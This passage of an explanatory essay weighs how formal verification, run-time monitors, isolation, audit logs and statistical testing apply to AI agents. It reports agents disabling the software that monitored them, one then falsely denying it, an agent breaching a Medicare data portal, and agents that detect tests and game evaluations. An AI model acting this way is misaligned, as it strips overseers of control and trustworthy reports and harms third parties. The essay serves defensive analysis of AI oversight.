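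Engineers can reduce m by making the model deliberately pessimistic, for example by assuming that brakes are weaker than they are. They can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup when the two disagree, as Assured Autonomy's monitors did. Both remedies work best when experts already know which quantities matter, as with an electricity grid, whose voltages, flows and limits engineers have measured for a century. The remedies work less well for a general-purpose assistant that sends messages to people, because no one can write an equation for what a reader will do next.

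The critics seem to be right about general-purpose systems, and the supporters about some well-understood machinery. A middle course that gets less attention in this debate is to prove properties of the software around an AI, such as what the AI is allowed to access. HACMS did this for a helicopter's camera software without modelling the world beyond the aircraft.

### What would the 2016 methods have done about rogue agents?

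By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) had already reported in August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent but said it had no satisfying explanation.

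The network that steered Boeing's plane in the Assured Autonomy era could only suggest steering commands, so it could not switch off its run-time monitor, the contingency manager. By contrast, an agent that writes and runs code can often change any file its user can change, including its monitor's settings. Engineers can address this by keeping the monitor where the agent has no authority to alter it. seL4's developers had proved years earlier that a program cannot gain more authority than its permissions grant. This protection is probably the most useful thing the 2016 programmes offered, though it fails if an engineer grants the wrong permissions or an agent persuades a person to change them.

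The monitor also has to recognise a harmful action. "Weakens security" is harder to define than "more than eight metres from the centreline", since deleting a log file may be sabotage or routine maintenance. Checking every action would also be slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in an hour and each check takes two seconds, the checks take about five and a half hours. DARPA therefore suggests that only high-stakes actions should wait for approval. If those are 1% of the total, the delay falls to 200 seconds, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are high-stakes.

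Isolation would have done less to prevent another incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A verified kernel can stop a program from escaping through a flaw in the operating system, but it won't stop a program with legitimate internet access from using that access to attack somebody else's website. Engineers could prevent such attacks by restricting the agent to a list of approved sites, but that would make it much less useful.

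The false denial is a good argument for Matheny's auditable systems. Investigators who have a complete record of an agent's commands do not need to rely on its own account, provided the agent cannot edit the record. Verifying the network itself would have contributed almost nothing, because the models are far too large and nobody has a formal definition of the property to prove.

Agents undermine statistical testing more than any other method. RAND's calculation holds only if a system behaves in service as it did in the test, but DARPA warns that capable agents can learn that they are being tested and game the evaluation. Even three million clean test runs would reveal very little about how such an agent behaves when it believes it is not being tested.
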